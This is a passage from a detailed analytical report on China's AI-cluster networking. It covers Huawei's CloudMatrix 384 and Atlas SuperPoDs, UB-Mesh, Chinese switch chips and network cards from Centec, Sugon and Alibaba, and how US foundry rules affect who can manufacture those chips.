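Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow tested the system with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as V3. They used 256 of the 384 chips, 96 for reading prompts and 160 for generating answers. The table gives tokens per second per chip, with tokens per second per teraflop of peak 8-bit computing power in parentheses. The Nvidia figures come from published results.

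| System | Reading prompts | Reading prompts, near-ideal balance | Generating answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, CloudMatrix 384 | 5,655 (3.76) | 6,688 (4.45) | 1,943 (1.29) |
| Nvidia H100, SGLang software | 6,288 (3.18) | 7,417 (3.75) | 2,172 (1.10) |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's blog | 4,026 (2.03) | – | 1,850 (0.93) |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's test profile | – | 7,839 (3.96) | 2,325 (1.17) |

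Huawei's headline figure of 6,688 is a projection that assumes work is divided perfectly evenly among the experts. In Huawei's measurements, the 910C was slower than the H100 but used its computing power more efficiently.

That measure of efficiency favours Huawei when the model generates answers, because generation depends heavily on memory speed. The 910C has about three-quarters of the H800's peak 8-bit computing power but almost the same memory bandwidth, 3.2 TB/s compared with 3.35. For each TB/s of bandwidth, the 910C generates about 607 tokens per second, compared with 694 for the H800 in DeepSeek's test profile and 552 in DeepSeek's blog. The tests also differed in how many requests each chip handled at once, with 96 for Huawei and 128 for the faster Nvidia results.

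None of these comparisons isolates the network, since the chips and software also differ, but two other tests come closer. In the first, overlapping communication with computation sped up answer generation by only 6% to 9% on CloudMatrix 384, while SGLang's developers reported a 35% speedup on H100s. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to UnifiedBus, which leaves less waiting time for the overlap to remove. In the second, the system processed prompts up to 1.52 times as fast when it fetched stored results from earlier prompts over UnifiedBus instead of the management network.

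### UB-Mesh: fewer switches and optics

CloudMatrix 384 sends all traffic between its AI chips through switches. Huawei's UB-Mesh design replaces most of the switches with direct cables. Each of the eight chips on a board has a link to each of the other seven, which takes 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 links and no switch. A rack has eight such boards, and each chip also connects directly to the chip in the same position on every other board. Every chip therefore has 14 direct neighbours and can reach any of the other 63 chips in the rack by passing data through at most one other chip.

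Sixteen racks, with 1,024 chips in total, form a larger mesh of four rows and four columns. Each rack connects directly to the other three in its row and the other three in its column. Above this level, UB-Mesh uses large switches to connect up to 8,192 chips.

A mesh gives distant chips less bandwidth than a fat-tree does. Liao and colleagues consider this acceptable because most training traffic is local. In their analysis of an in-house model with 2 trillion parameters, tensor parallelism and splitting long texts across chips accounted for 97% of the traffic. Tensor traffic usually stays within groups of 8 to 64 neighbouring chips. Copper can therefore carry most of it, and only about 6% of the cables are optical.

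The paper estimates that UB-Mesh needs 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules than a full fat-tree. It puts the saving in purchase cost at a factor of 2.46 and the saving in running costs at 35%. If purchase makes up 70 of every 100 units spent on the fat-tree system, UB-Mesh costs:

70 ÷ 2.46 + 30 × 0.65 = about 48 units

At 95% of the fat-tree's performance, this gives about twice the performance for the same money, close to the paper's figure of 2.04 times. The prices are Huawei's own, and the performance figures come from a simulator that Huawei calibrated against prototype hardware.

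Much of the saving comes from the choice of baseline, a fat-tree that connects all 8,192 chips to one another at full scale-up speed. That is far more bandwidth than operators normally buy. UB-Mesh costs only about 15% less to buy than a system with the same mesh inside each rack but slower switched connections between racks.

The choice of models may also have biased the simulation towards a mesh. The mixture-of-experts models had 16 or 32 experts, while DeepSeek-V3 has 256. DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, which produced more than half the traffic in Huawei's analysis. A model like V3 would therefore send a larger share of its data to distant chips. Liao and colleagues say that UB-Mesh can split such traffic over several paths, but they don't report a training test with hundreds of experts.

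The paper's reliability figures are also estimates. For 8,192 chips, the expected time between network failures is 98.5 hours with UB-Mesh and 13.8 hours with the fat-tree. Optical links cause 574 of the fat-tree's 633 expected failures per year, but only 1.55 of UB-Mesh's 89. UB-Mesh uses 93% fewer optical modules, so at the same failure rate per module, they would cause about 40 failures per year. The UB-Mesh network would then fail about every 69 hours, which is still five times better than the fat-tree. Each rack also has a 65th chip that can take over if another one breaks.

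### The Atlas 950 and 960

In September 2025, Huawei announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, planned for release in the fourth quarter of 2026. The first one it showed in public, in July 2026, had 1,024 chips in 16 compute cabinets. 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site iFeng, still lists the maximum as 8,192.

| SuperPoD | Huawei's position in September 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
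|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 A3, up to 384 chips | More than 300 deployed | More than 1,000 deployed |
| Atlas 950 | Up to 8,192 chips in late 2026 | In commercial use; largest one shown has 1,024 chips |
| Atlas 960 | Up to 15,488 chips in late 2027 | Atlas 960E announced with up to 4,096 chips |

The deployment figures come from Huawei. The company also said in September 2026 that its Ascend 960 chips would arrive in the first and third quarters of 2027, earlier than planned (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). Huawei has not said it abandoned the larger versions, but 陈 (2026), in *一文看懂昇腾超节点*, an explainer on the Chinese technology site Zhidx, treats 1,024 chips as the size of the Atlas 950 generation and 4,096 as a fourfold increase.

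The Atlas 950 closely matches UB-Mesh in scale, as both have 64 chips per rack, 1,024 chips in 16 racks and a maximum of 8,192 chips. UB-Mesh uses copper cables between neighbouring racks, whereas Eric Xu said that fibre would link all of the Atlas 950's cabinets.

Connecting the Atlas 960E's 4,096 chips by fibre would take 48,000 ordinary 800 Gb/s transceivers, according to Huawei (2026), or almost 12 per chip. Huawei instead uses 5,500 optical engines called Hi-ONE. Each carries 7.2 Tb/s, as much as nine of those transceivers, and sits close to the computing chip, so the electrical signal travels only a short distance. Huawei says this design saves more than 550 kilowatts, or at least 11 watts for each transceiver replaced.

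### Buyers and training runs

State-owned telecoms operators are the largest known buyers. The Zhidx (智东西) article *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026) describes a China Mobile tender for SuperPoDs with 20,480 AI chips, plus storage equipment and 448 RoCE switches. China Mobile proposed to divide the order, worth about 11.7 billion yuan ($1.7 billion), among five Chinese server makers. The article doesn't name the chip generation or the switch maker. SuperPoDs still need a scale-out network to connect them, and a buyer could build it with Ethernet switches that use Broadcom chips.

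China Mobile had already bought more than 10,000 Ascend chips in SuperPoDs for its data centre in Hohhot, according to 快科技's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026). It bought them in two rounds for a total of 3.35 billion yuan, or less than 335,000 yuan per chip. The larger tender works out at about 570,000 yuan per chip. The difference may mean China Mobile is now buying a newer generation, but the tender also includes switches and storage.

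Figures for later purchases are less certain. *昇腾超节点放量加速 国产算力从备选变必选* (2026), a brief on the Chinese financial site CFi (中财网), reports that two China Mobile purchases totaled more than 72,600 chips and about 30 billion yuan. An earlier CFi brief, *华为昇腾超节点规模商用 国产算力进入系统级优化时代* (2026), gives a similar number of chips but only 11.7 billion yuan, which matches the price of the first tender alone. The earlier brief also reports that China Telecom has Atlas 950 SuperPoDs in a pool of about 10,000 chips. Neither brief names the research reports it draws on.

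DeepSeek, a private company, expects to cut the price of its Pro model substantially once Atlas 950 SuperPoDs ship in volume, according to 东方财富网's *华为业界最大规模超节点真机首次亮相* (2026). That suggests DeepSeek plans to serve the model on them, though not necessarily to train on them.

There is little evidence of model training on Huawei's SuperPoDs. *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒* (李, 2026), an article in the business newspaper Yicai, reports Huawei's claim that its 384-chip system is the only Chinese SuperPoD to have trained a state-of-the-art model. Nobody outside Huawei can check this claim without the name of the model or the number of chips. China Telecom has documented training on about 8,000 Ascend chips, but a 200 Gb/s RoCE network connected those servers. Huawei has advertised training speeds for the Atlas 950 but has not tied them to a named model. A long training run that began when the system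 entered commercial use in 2026 might not be public yet.

### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's racks

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is the usual comparison because it came out at about the same time. The table uses Zuo and colleagues' figures for Huawei's system and Nvidia's published specifications for the NVL72. The power figures are 2025 estimates by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
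|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit computing power | 289 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Scale-up bandwidth, each direction | 151 TB/s | 65 TB/s | 2.3 |
| Scale-up switch chips | 448 | 18 | 25 |
| Scale-up transceivers | About 5,400 | None, copper cables | – |
| Power | About 559 kW | About 145 kW | 3.9 |

The NVL72 needs no transceivers for its scale-up network because all 72 chips are in one rack, close enough to connect with copper. Huawei has to spread its weaker chips over 16 racks. Its system uses about 2.4 times as much electricity as the NVL72 for the same amount of 16-bit computation.

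The extra electricity costs much less than the chips. At an assumed 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the extra 414 kilowatts would cost about 1.8 million yuan a year, while 384 chips would cost almost 129 million yuan at the average Hohhot price.

Nvidia's lead per chip is much larger with its newer racks. Eric Xu compared the full 8,192-chip Atlas 950 with the NVL144, a rack that Nvidia planned to launch in the second half of 2026. He said Huawei's system had 56.8 times as many AI chips but only 6.7 times as much computing power, which makes each Nvidia chip about 8.5 times as powerful as an Ascend 950. He counted each die as a chip, and Nvidia puts two dies in each package, so the gap per package is about 17 times, compared with about 3.3 times between the GB200 and the 910C in 8-bit arithmetic.

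His figures also imply that one NVL144 rack has about 1.2 exaflops of 8-bit computing power (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). The Atlas 950 that Huawei showed in July has 1 exaflop, so its 16 cabinets of AI chips have slightly less computing power than a single Nvidia rack. But at 2 TB/s per chip, counting both directions, its 1,024 chips have about eight times the rack's total scale-up bandwidth.

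### Can a better network make up for weaker chips?

In *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, a commentary on the Chinese trade site IT168, 陶 (2026) concedes that China's AI chips may be eight to ten years behind Nvidia's on some measures but argues that system engineering can compensate. 陈 reports that communication can take more than 40% of training time in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Huawei supports the same argument as 陶 with a simulation, also reported by 陈, in which building the cluster from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips instead of eight-chip servers raised the share of computing power in use by a factor of 2.75.

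That factor is hard to reconcile with the 40% figure. If communication takes 40% of the time, removing all of it would make training only 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). Training could become 2.75 times as fast only if the chips in the eight-chip servers spent at least 64% of their time communicating or waiting. Some models may run that inefficiently on a conventional cluster, but developers could also adapt them to the network, as DeepSeek did.

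The case against relying on the network is a matter of multiplication:

useful computation = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed in use

A better network mainly improves the last term. If a conventional cluster already uses 40% of its peak speed, even a perfect network can multiply its useful computation by at most 2.5. That is well short of the gap between an Ascend 950 and Nvidia's newest chips, so Huawei has to use more chips to make up the rest.

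Huawei's output of AI chips is limited. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. By Huawei's own count, it deployed about 700 more of its 384-chip SuperPoDs between September 2025 and September 2026, which would contain up to 269,000 chips. Those chips would have about as much 16-bit computing power as 81,000 GB200 chips. Huawei also sells Ascend chips in other products, so this isn't its total output.

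The network still matters when chips are scarce. DeepSeek's V3 needed only 2,048 H800s, and even part of Huawei's output could train many models of that size. For a single large job, a SuperPoD lets a developer spread a model over hundreds of weak chips without the slowdown that DeepSeek had to program around. The chip shortage matters more for how many large training runs China can do at once and how many people can use the finished models.

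### Where Huawei's switch chips and network cards come from

Huawei designs its own switch chips but doesn't disclose which foundry makes the ones for UnifiedBus. The most likely manufacturer is SMIC, China's largest foundry, because US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence since September 2020, and Huawei delivered its first UnifiedBus SuperPoDs in 2025. TSMC could still have made the chips if Huawei used older stock or bought them through intermediaries. The research firm TechInsights has found TSMC-made dies inside Huawei's Ascend chips, so chips sold under Huawei's name are not necessarily made in China. A similar teardown of a UnifiedBus switch chip could show which foundry made it.

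Huawei's switch chip probably doesn't need the most advanced factory. A second-layer chip in CloudMatrix 384 has 48 ports of 224 Gb/s, or about 10.8 Tb/s in total. TSMC made Broadcom's slightly faster Tomahawk 3, which handles 12.8 Tb/s, with an old 16-nanometre process. The modest capacity of each chip helps explain why Huawei needs 448 of them. If SMIC makes them on the same production lines as the AI chips, every additional switch chip uses capacity that could go to making AI chips.

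Huawei's Ethernet switches are harder to manufacture. In March 2026, Huawei announced a 51.2 Tb/s switch with 128 ports of 400 Gb/s, the same capacity as a switch with Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 (Huawei, 2026). The announcement does not show that Huawei can make a single chip of that capacity, because a vendor can also build such a switch from six 25.6 Tb/s chips.

Huawei needs fewer separate network cards than Nvidia. Each die of a 910C has its own 200 Gb/s RDMA interface, so the AI chips connect to the scale-out network without a card. A server has one card, Huawei's Qingtian, for the management network, while DeepSeek's H800 servers need eight InfiniBand cards for their AI chips. Huawei therefore depends on whoever manufactures its AI chips for most of its RDMA interfaces.

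## Can other Chinese companies replace foreign switch chips and network cards?

Chinese companies other than Huawei can already replace some foreign networking equipment, mostly with slower parts. Centec's fastest switch chip in volume use handles 25.6 Tb/s, a capacity that Broadcom first shipped in 2019. Sugon sells a substitute for Nvidia's 400 Gb/s InfiniBand and says it has connected 100,000 AI chips with it. Operators can often make up for slower switch chips by using more of them, so replacing foreign chips depends largely on which foundries will make the Chinese ones and in what quantity.

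### Whose chips are inside H3C, Ruijie and ZTE switches

H3C's S9827 and Ruijie's RG-S6990 switch lines include models with a total capacity of 51.2 Tb/s, split into either 128 ports of 400 Gb/s or 64 ports of 800 Gb/s. Centec, the main Chinese company that sells switch chips to other vendors, was still verifying its first 51.2 Tb/s chip in November 2026. The switch chips in these models are therefore almost certainly foreign, and most likely Broadcom's.

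Huawei could in principle supply H3C and Ruijie, but it competes with them. Switch vendors avoid building products around a competitor's chip, according to the summary of Centec's annual report (盛科通信, *2025年年度报告摘要*, 2026). H3C's own chip unit has designed a network processor for routers, the Engiant 660, but it handles only about 1.2 Tb/s.

ZTE, by contrast, designs many of its own chips. A ZTE brochure on networks between data centres lists switching chips of 8.8, 20 and more than 40 Tb/s, though not all are on sale. ZTE says it has one generation in use, one in development and one planned. These chips also carry traffic inside optical transport equipment, so their capacities are not directly comparable with those of Broadcom's Ethernet chips. ZTE's Ethernet forwarding chips have lower capacities, up to 7.2 Tb/s in the current generation.

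Some buyers now ask for Chinese technology. In March 2026, China Mobile held its first central tender for RoCE switches, including 12.8 and 51.2 Tb/s models. According to *以太网交换芯片国产替代先锋，Scaleup超节点需求正在爆发* (张, 2026), a research note from the Chinese broker Shanxi Securities, 73.2% of the switches were classed as "indigenous and controllable". Some of the 51.2 Tb/s models were in this class, and these probably use Huawei's chips or several slower Chinese chips each. The other 26.8% of the switches were not, so even a state-owned operator seems to have still had a use for switches with foreign chips.

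### Centec and Broadcom

Centec's switch chips range from 0.1 to 25.6 Tb/s. On 3 November 2026, the company told investors that customers had spent more than a year designing products around its 12.8 and 25.6 Tb/s chips and had begun volume production, according to 东方财富网's *盛科通信：12.8T/25.6T产品已在客户处进入量产应用阶段* (2026).

| Switch chip capacity | Broadcom's first shipments | Centec's position in November 2026 | Time since Broadcom's first shipments |
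|---|---|---|---|
| 25.6 Tb/s | December 2019 | Customers in volume production | 6.9 years |
| 51.2 Tb/s | August 2022 | Prototype shown, still in verification | 4.2 years |
| 102.4 Tb/s | June 2025 | Not in its range | 1.4 years |

The 6.9-year figure overstates Centec's lag at 25.6 Tb/s, because chip makers first ship to equipment makers for testing, well before anyone uses the chip in volume. Centec was already promoting its chip in the first half of 2025, and some customers had begun to use it, so the gap between first deliveries is five and a half years or less. The gap in actual use is at least three years, since ByteDance was running a cluster of 12,288 AI chips on Broadcom's 25.6 Tb/s switch chips by September 2023.

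The timing of Centec's 51.2 Tb/s chip is less clear. The company showed a prototype with built-in optics in July 2026, according to 中财网's *盛科通信5.75亿大单落地 51.2T芯片与超节点双重爆发* (2026), an unsigned digest of brokers' research. 张 wrote in June that telecoms operators and some cloud companies were already testing the chip, but 中财网's *盛科通信-U 高端交换芯片放量 毛利率回升迎盈利拐点* (2026) still described it as in development and verification in November, so the operators may have received early samples.

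Brokers expect Centec's next-generation chip to reach volume production after 2027, according to 中财网's *盛科通信高端芯片量产在即 AI算力网络国产替代加速* (2026). If that is the 51.2 Tb/s chip, Centec will be more than four years behind Broadcom, which was shipping its own in volume by mid-2023. Broadcom released a 102.4 Tb/s chip with built-in optics in October 2025, according to the trade magazine CompoTech Asia. Edgecore announced the first commercial switches of that capacity in February 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Edgecore Debuts First 102.4 Tbps Open Switches for AI Fabrics* (2026).

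Announcements by Chinese companies often run well ahead of actual use.

| Product | Announced or shown | With customers | In volume use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centec 25.6 Tb/s chip | Before 2025 | By early 2025 | Yes, according to Centec |
| Centec 51.2 Tb/s chip | Prototype in July 2026 | Possibly since June 2026 | No |
| Alibaba 102.4 Tb/s switch with four Chinese chips | March 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
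| Sugon 400 Gb/s cards and switches | March 2026 | By February 2026 | Yes, according to Sugon |
| Sugon 800 and 1,600 Gb/s cards and switches | Planned | No | No |

Centec is also small. It sold 831 million yuan of switch chips in 2025 and spent 679 million yuan, or 59% of its total revenue, on research, according to 财信证券 (2026), another Chinese broker. The research firm LightCounting put the world market for Ethernet switch chips at about $4 billion that year, which gives Centec a share of about 3%. Most of Centec's sales are for office and business networks, so its share in AI clusters was probably lower.

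Centec's revenue rose 37% to 1.14 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, though it still made a loss. In August, it announced an order worth more than 575 million yuan, half of its 2025 revenue. The buyer was a distributor controlled by one of Centec's main shareholders, so the order does not show how many chips data centres have bought.

Large orders from cloud companies would be a clearer sign of demand. 中财网's *盛科通信高端交换芯片放量 AI超节点加速落地* (2026) reports that Alibaba uses Centec's 12.8 and 25.6 Tb/s chips in volume in one of its scale-up systems. This is weak evidence because the digest is unsigned and misdates Centec's half-year results by two years.

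To catch up, Centec (盛科通信) plans to raise up to 4.8 billion yuan by selling shares. Its draft prospectus, *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书（申报稿）* (2026), assigns 3.3 billion yuan to a project for the next generation of switch chips, almost five times its total research spending in 2025. Centec acknowledges in the prospectus that foreign companies still dominate fast switch chips.

### How Alibaba uses four slower chips

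In March 2026, Alibaba presented a 102.4 Tb/s switch that contains four Chinese chips of 25.6 Tb/s each, according to 张. The switch has the same total capacity as one with Broadcom's newest chip, but each of its four chips serves a separate network plane, much as Alibaba's HPN splits traffic over two planes.

Suppose each AI chip has a 400 Gb/s network card with four ports of 100 Gb/s, one for each plane. A 25.6 Tb/s chip can then serve 256 ports instead of 64. By the fat-tree formulas, each two-layer plane connects:

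256²/2 = 32,768 endpoints, with 3 × 256/2 = 384 switch chips

Four planes need 1,536 chips in 384 switches. A network of 102.4 Tb/s chips would connect the same 32,768 endpoints at 400 Gb/s with 384 chips, also in 384 switches. With four planes, the operator has to buy four times as many chips, which together use more electricity, but it doesn't need a third layer or extra switches.

With this method, data can't cross from one plane to another inside the switch, so the network card has to divide traffic evenly among its ports and keep working if one plane fails. DeepSeek's ConnectX-7 cards could not fully support this. An operator that replaces one fast Broadcom chip with several Chinese ones may therefore become more dependent on advanced network cards.

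### Sugon's substitute for InfiniBand

Sugon launched scaleFabric, a set of 400 Gb/s network cards, switches, and management software, in March 2026. In the online note *ScaleFabric*, supercomputing specialist Lockwood (2026) classifies it as a version of 400 Gb/s InfiniBand and lists a single-port card and two 80-port switches, one of them liquid-cooled.

The scaleFabric switch has a capacity of 64 Tb/s, counting both directions, according to *AI算力的“网线瓶颈”，中科曙光如何破？*, a Chinese technology column (铑科技, 2026). Ethernet vendors count each port's speed only once, which would make it 32 Tb/s, or 80 ports of 400 Gb/s. A three-layer fat-tree of these switches could therefore connect 80³/4 = 128,000 endpoints, compared with 65,536 for Nvidia's 64-port Quantum-2.

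Sugon says a single scaleFabric network can connect about 100,000 AI chips. Standard InfiniBand uses 16-bit addresses, which allow only about 49,000 individual endpoints and switches in one subnet. If every AI chip has its own network card, scaleFabric must extend the standard. That may be why Chinese reports often call it "InfiniBand-like".

In a May 2026 reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, Sugon said that scaleFabric was running six clusters of 10,000 AI chips each in Zhengzhou. In July, it announced an all-Chinese cluster of 100,000 chips, according to the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (陈, 2026, *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了*). More than 70 applications had run on at least 10,000 of the chips. That doesn't show that one training job has used all 100,000, which would be a much harder test of the network.

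The published speed tests are hard to interpret. The Chinese news report *攻克大模型算力互联关键技术，国产 IBGDA 实现规模化落地* (李, 2026) gives a delay of 260 nanoseconds per switch and less than one microsecond "end to end" through three switches, and calls this equal to Nvidia's 400 Gb/s InfiniBand. Three switches alone take 780 nanoseconds, which leaves less than 220 for two network cards and four cables. But 铑科技 gives the card's end-to-end delay as 0.9 microseconds, so the three-switch figure probably leaves out the cards.

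李 also reports that scaleFabric's delay through three switches is about 63% lower than that of common RoCE equipment. DeepSeek's measurements make this plausible if the figure excludes delay in the network cards. In its tests, the extra switches added 0.9 microseconds with Nvidia's InfiniBand and 2.0 with RoCE, so InfiniBand's added delay was 55% lower. For the complete trip between servers, its delay was only 34% lower. The measurements 李 reports have no named tester, and the other performance figures for scaleFabric come from Sugon, so none of them counts as independent.

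Sugon describes scaleFabric as 100% self-developed, from the circuits that send data to the management software. That claim refers to design and does not identify the foundry. In the same reply to the stock exchange, Sugon says it plans to use Chinese chips in place of the Broadcom ones that connect drives and processors inside its storage systems. It was therefore still using Broadcom parts in some products almost seven years after BIS put it on the Entity List.

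### Network cards from Alibaba and start-ups

Several Chinese start-ups, including Yusur, Jaguar Microsystems and Nebula Matrix, design RDMA cards or data-processing units. A data-processing unit is a network card with its own processors, which can take over storage and security tasks from the server. Alibaba introduced its own unit, the CIPU, in 2022 and uses it to offer cloud customers RDMA over Ethernet.

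A network card designed for cloud servers may not suit AI training. A cloud provider needs to keep thousands of customers' traffic separate, while a training cluster needs a few very large transfers to finish at the same moment. Alibaba has the engineers to adapt its own cards and software to each other. A smaller operator would need a supplier to do that work and would struggle to test a new card at full scale before buying it.

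Huawei's and Sugon's customers can avoid some of this work because each company sells AI systems and a network designed to work together. The work is harder for an operator that wants to connect AI chips from one Chinese company with network cards from another and switches from a third.

Sugon is leading work on a national standard for RDMA networks that could help Chinese companies replace foreign equipment. The plan covers network settings, monitoring and fault-finding in AI clusters, according to 金融界's *国内首个RDMA高速网络国家标准获批立项，中科曙光牵头，之江实验室、摩尔线程等共同起草* (2026). The drafters include Centec, Moore Threads (an AI chip maker) and units of China's three big telecoms operators. The government has approved the project, but the drafters still have to write the standard. The article also says that foreign companies have long dominated RDMA networks and that different vendors' equipment is often incompatible.

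### ETH-X, OISA and ALS

Chinese companies are also developing rival standards for scale-up networks, as alternatives to NVLink and UnifiedBus.

| Standard | Main backer | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| ETH-X | Tencent | Builds on Ethernet |
| OISA | China Mobile | Its own protocol for linking AI chips from different makers |
| ALS | Alibaba | Can use UALink, an open standard from a mostly American group of companies |

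The first version of OISA connects 128 AI chips at 800 GB/s each through eight switch chips of 51.2 Tb/s, according to 张. The figures match if 800 GB/s counts both directions:

128 chips × 400 GB/s × 8 bits = 409.6 Tb/s = 8 × 51.2 Tb/s

With 25.6 Tb/s switch chips, the same group would need 16 of them, each with a 200 Gb/s port for every AI chip, but still only one layer of switches. Slower switch chips are therefore less of a problem in a group of this size than in a scale-out network with thousands of endpoints, as long as each AI chip has enough links to reach all 16 switch chips.

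Centec helped write the OISA standard. An independent supplier has an advantage because AI chip makers may not want to depend on Huawei for their switches. But supporting several standards costs money, and a supplier that chooses the wrong one could be left with a chip few customers want. 陈 and colleagues at Soochow Securities, a Chinese broker, expected in April 2026 that Ethernet would become the main approach, which would let suppliers share more technology between their scale-up and scale-out chips.

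Forecasts of the market for scale-up switch chips are unreliable. The 中财网 digest on Centec's large order cites an estimate that China's market will exceed 140 billion yuan in 2028. The estimate assumes one switch chip for every four to eight AI chips in systems such as CloudMatrix 384. But Zuo and colleagues count more switch chips than AI chips in CloudMatrix 384, and OISA's design has one switch chip for every 16 AI chips. The ratio depends mostly on the capacity of each switch chip, so a forecast that applies one ratio to all systems is of little use.

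### What makes these parts hard to replace

A switch chip communicates through high-speed serial circuits (SerDes), which turn data inside the chip into a fast stream of electrical signals and recover the data at the other end. Only a limited number of these circuits fit around a chip, so designers have to make each one faster. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 reaches 102.4 Tb/s with 512 circuits of 200 Gb/s. The same number of 100 Gb/s circuits would reach only 51.2 Tb/s.

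Sugon and ZTE both advertise their own 112 Gb/s-class circuits, which each carry 100 Gb/s of useful data. If their claims are right, Chinese companies have the basic technology for a 51.2 Tb/s chip. Putting hundreds of these circuits on one chip is still difficult, because each must recover a weak signal next to many others and the chip must get rid of the heat. Engineers also have to redesign the circuits for each foundry's process, for example when a company moves from TSMC to SMIC.

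Congestion is another difficulty. When too much data arrives at one port, an Ethernet switch can tell the sender to pause, but data already on its way continues to arrive. On a 100-metre fibre, a signal takes about half a microsecond each way. At 400 Gb/s, or 50 GB/s, the switch has to find room for:

50 GB/s × 1 microsecond = 50 kilobytes per port

The switch needs extra memory to allow for delays inside the equipment. If it signals a pause too late, it loses data. If it signals too early, links sit idle, and pauses can spread until several switches block one another. The right settings depend on the chip's memory, the cables and the traffic, so operators that spent years tuning networks for Broadcom's chips have to repeat part of that work for Centec's.

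InfiniBand and scaleFabric avoid this by having the receiver tell the sender in advance how much buffer space it has free. That makes the network easier to tune, but an operator has to buy the cards and switches as a set.

Software makes network cards harder to replace than switch chips. Many operators run their switches on open software such as SONiC, which has a standard interface to the chip, so they can change to another chip that supports the interface without rewriting all their software. Training software often depends on Nvidia's NCCL library for exchanges such as gradient sums, and DeepSeek's software lets Nvidia's AI chips write requests directly to Nvidia's network cards. A Chinese card has to support the same method to match the speed of Nvidia's cards.

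Sugon says it has done this for scaleFabric and adapted DeepEP, DeepSeek's software for expert traffic, to its cards. 李 reports that it makes small transfers up to a hundred times as efficient as handling them on the server's main processor, but the comparison doesn't measure how much faster a whole model trains. The problem is also smaller in an all-Chinese cluster, where developers have to replace Nvidia's libraries for the AI chips anyway.

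### Could TSMC make a Chinese switch chip?

Centec, like Broadcom, relies on foundries to make its chips. Centec's Entity List status does not automatically stop a foreign foundry from supplying it, but its prospectus warns that further US measures could disrupt suppliers' production or support. A rule that BIS issued in January 2025 could also stop TSMC from making Centec's larger chips.

BIS introduced this foundry due diligence rule after TSMC-made dies turned up in Huawei's AI chips. The SemiAnalysis report *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described how Huawei had obtained thousands of advanced TSMC wafers through other Chinese chip designers, Bitmain and Sophgo. The rule requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made with a process of 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip for data centres, unless it qualifies for an exception.

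One exception is for designers on a BIS-approved list. Another, which Chinese companies cannot use, is for certain companies based in Taiwan and allied countries. The remaining exception requires the foundry or an approved packaging company to confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without the stacked memory used in AI chips, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

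The rule estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the chip's area by how many the process can fit into each square millimetre. TSMC's 16-nanometre process fits about 29 million, and chip-making machines can't print a single die much larger than 850 square millimetres:

850 × 29 million = about 25 billion transistors

Therefore, any single die made with that process, such as Broadcom's 12.8 Tb/s chip, passes. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, so a chip reaches 30 billion transistors at only 330 square millimetres. Broadcom's 25.6 Tb/s Tomahawk 4, made with the 7-nanometre process, has about 31 billion transistors, and Nvidia's Quantum-2 switch chip has 57 billion.

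A Chinese 25.6 Tb/s chip would thus be close to the limit, and a 51.2 Tb/s chip would probably exceed it. TSMC would then have to treat the switch chip as a restricted AI chip and get a licence to send it to China. BIS did not intend its AI chip controls to cover switches, but the presumption applies whatever the chip is for. TSMC can make an equally large switch chip for Broadcom without this problem.

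It is unclear how strictly BIS enforces the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out in June 2026 that guidance BIS had issued the day before did not commit it to enforcing TSMC's extra checks on orders for AI chips, according to Asia Times. He warned that Chinese companies could use intermediaries in other countries to get the chips. TSMC may still refuse large Chinese orders to avoid the risk.

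Centec has also begun licensing its designs. A licensee buys the chips from Centec's suppliers, sells them to customers and pays Centec a fee. Licensing brought in 61 million yuan in 2025, almost seven times as much as the year before. Centec says it does this to diversify its sales. Licensing may also make its business less vulnerable to the Entity List, because the licensee places the order. But the transistor limit still applies if the chip's designer is Chinese.

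### Would switch chips take SMIC's capacity from AI chips?

If TSMC is not an option, SMIC is the obvious alternative for large switch chips. 张 lists a capacity shortage and delays in adopting a Chinese manufacturing process among the risks for Centec, which suggests that the company is preparing to use a Chinese foundry. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that SMIC was about five years behind TSMC and noted rumours that many of SMIC's large chips were defective.

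SMIC's 7-nanometre lines also make Huawei's AI chips, so making switch chips could take up some of the lines' capacity. The number of switch chips needed depends on the network design. DeepSeek's full design of eight two-layer networks needs one 25.6 Tb/s switch chip for about every 21 AI chips, and a full three-layer fat-tree needs one for about every 13. Kessler's upper limit for Huawei's 2025 output was 200,000 AI chips, which would need about 9,400 to 15,600 switch chips.

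Each Ascend 910C has two dies, so 200,000 chips need 400,000 dies. If a switch chip takes about as much silicon as one die and has a similar defect rate, switch chips for the scale-out network would need 2% to 4% as much wafer capacity as the AI chips. A scale-up network like OISA's, with one 25.6 Tb/s switch chip for every eight AI chips, would add about 6%. Together, the two networks would need roughly one wafer of switch chips for every ten to twelve wafers of AI chips.

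SMIC could make slower switch chips, such as 12.8 Tb/s ones, with its older 14-nanometre process and keep its 7-nanometre lines for AI chips. Operators would need more switches, but this may be worthwhile because China has few other ways to make AI chips.

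## What leverage does China hold over networking equipment?

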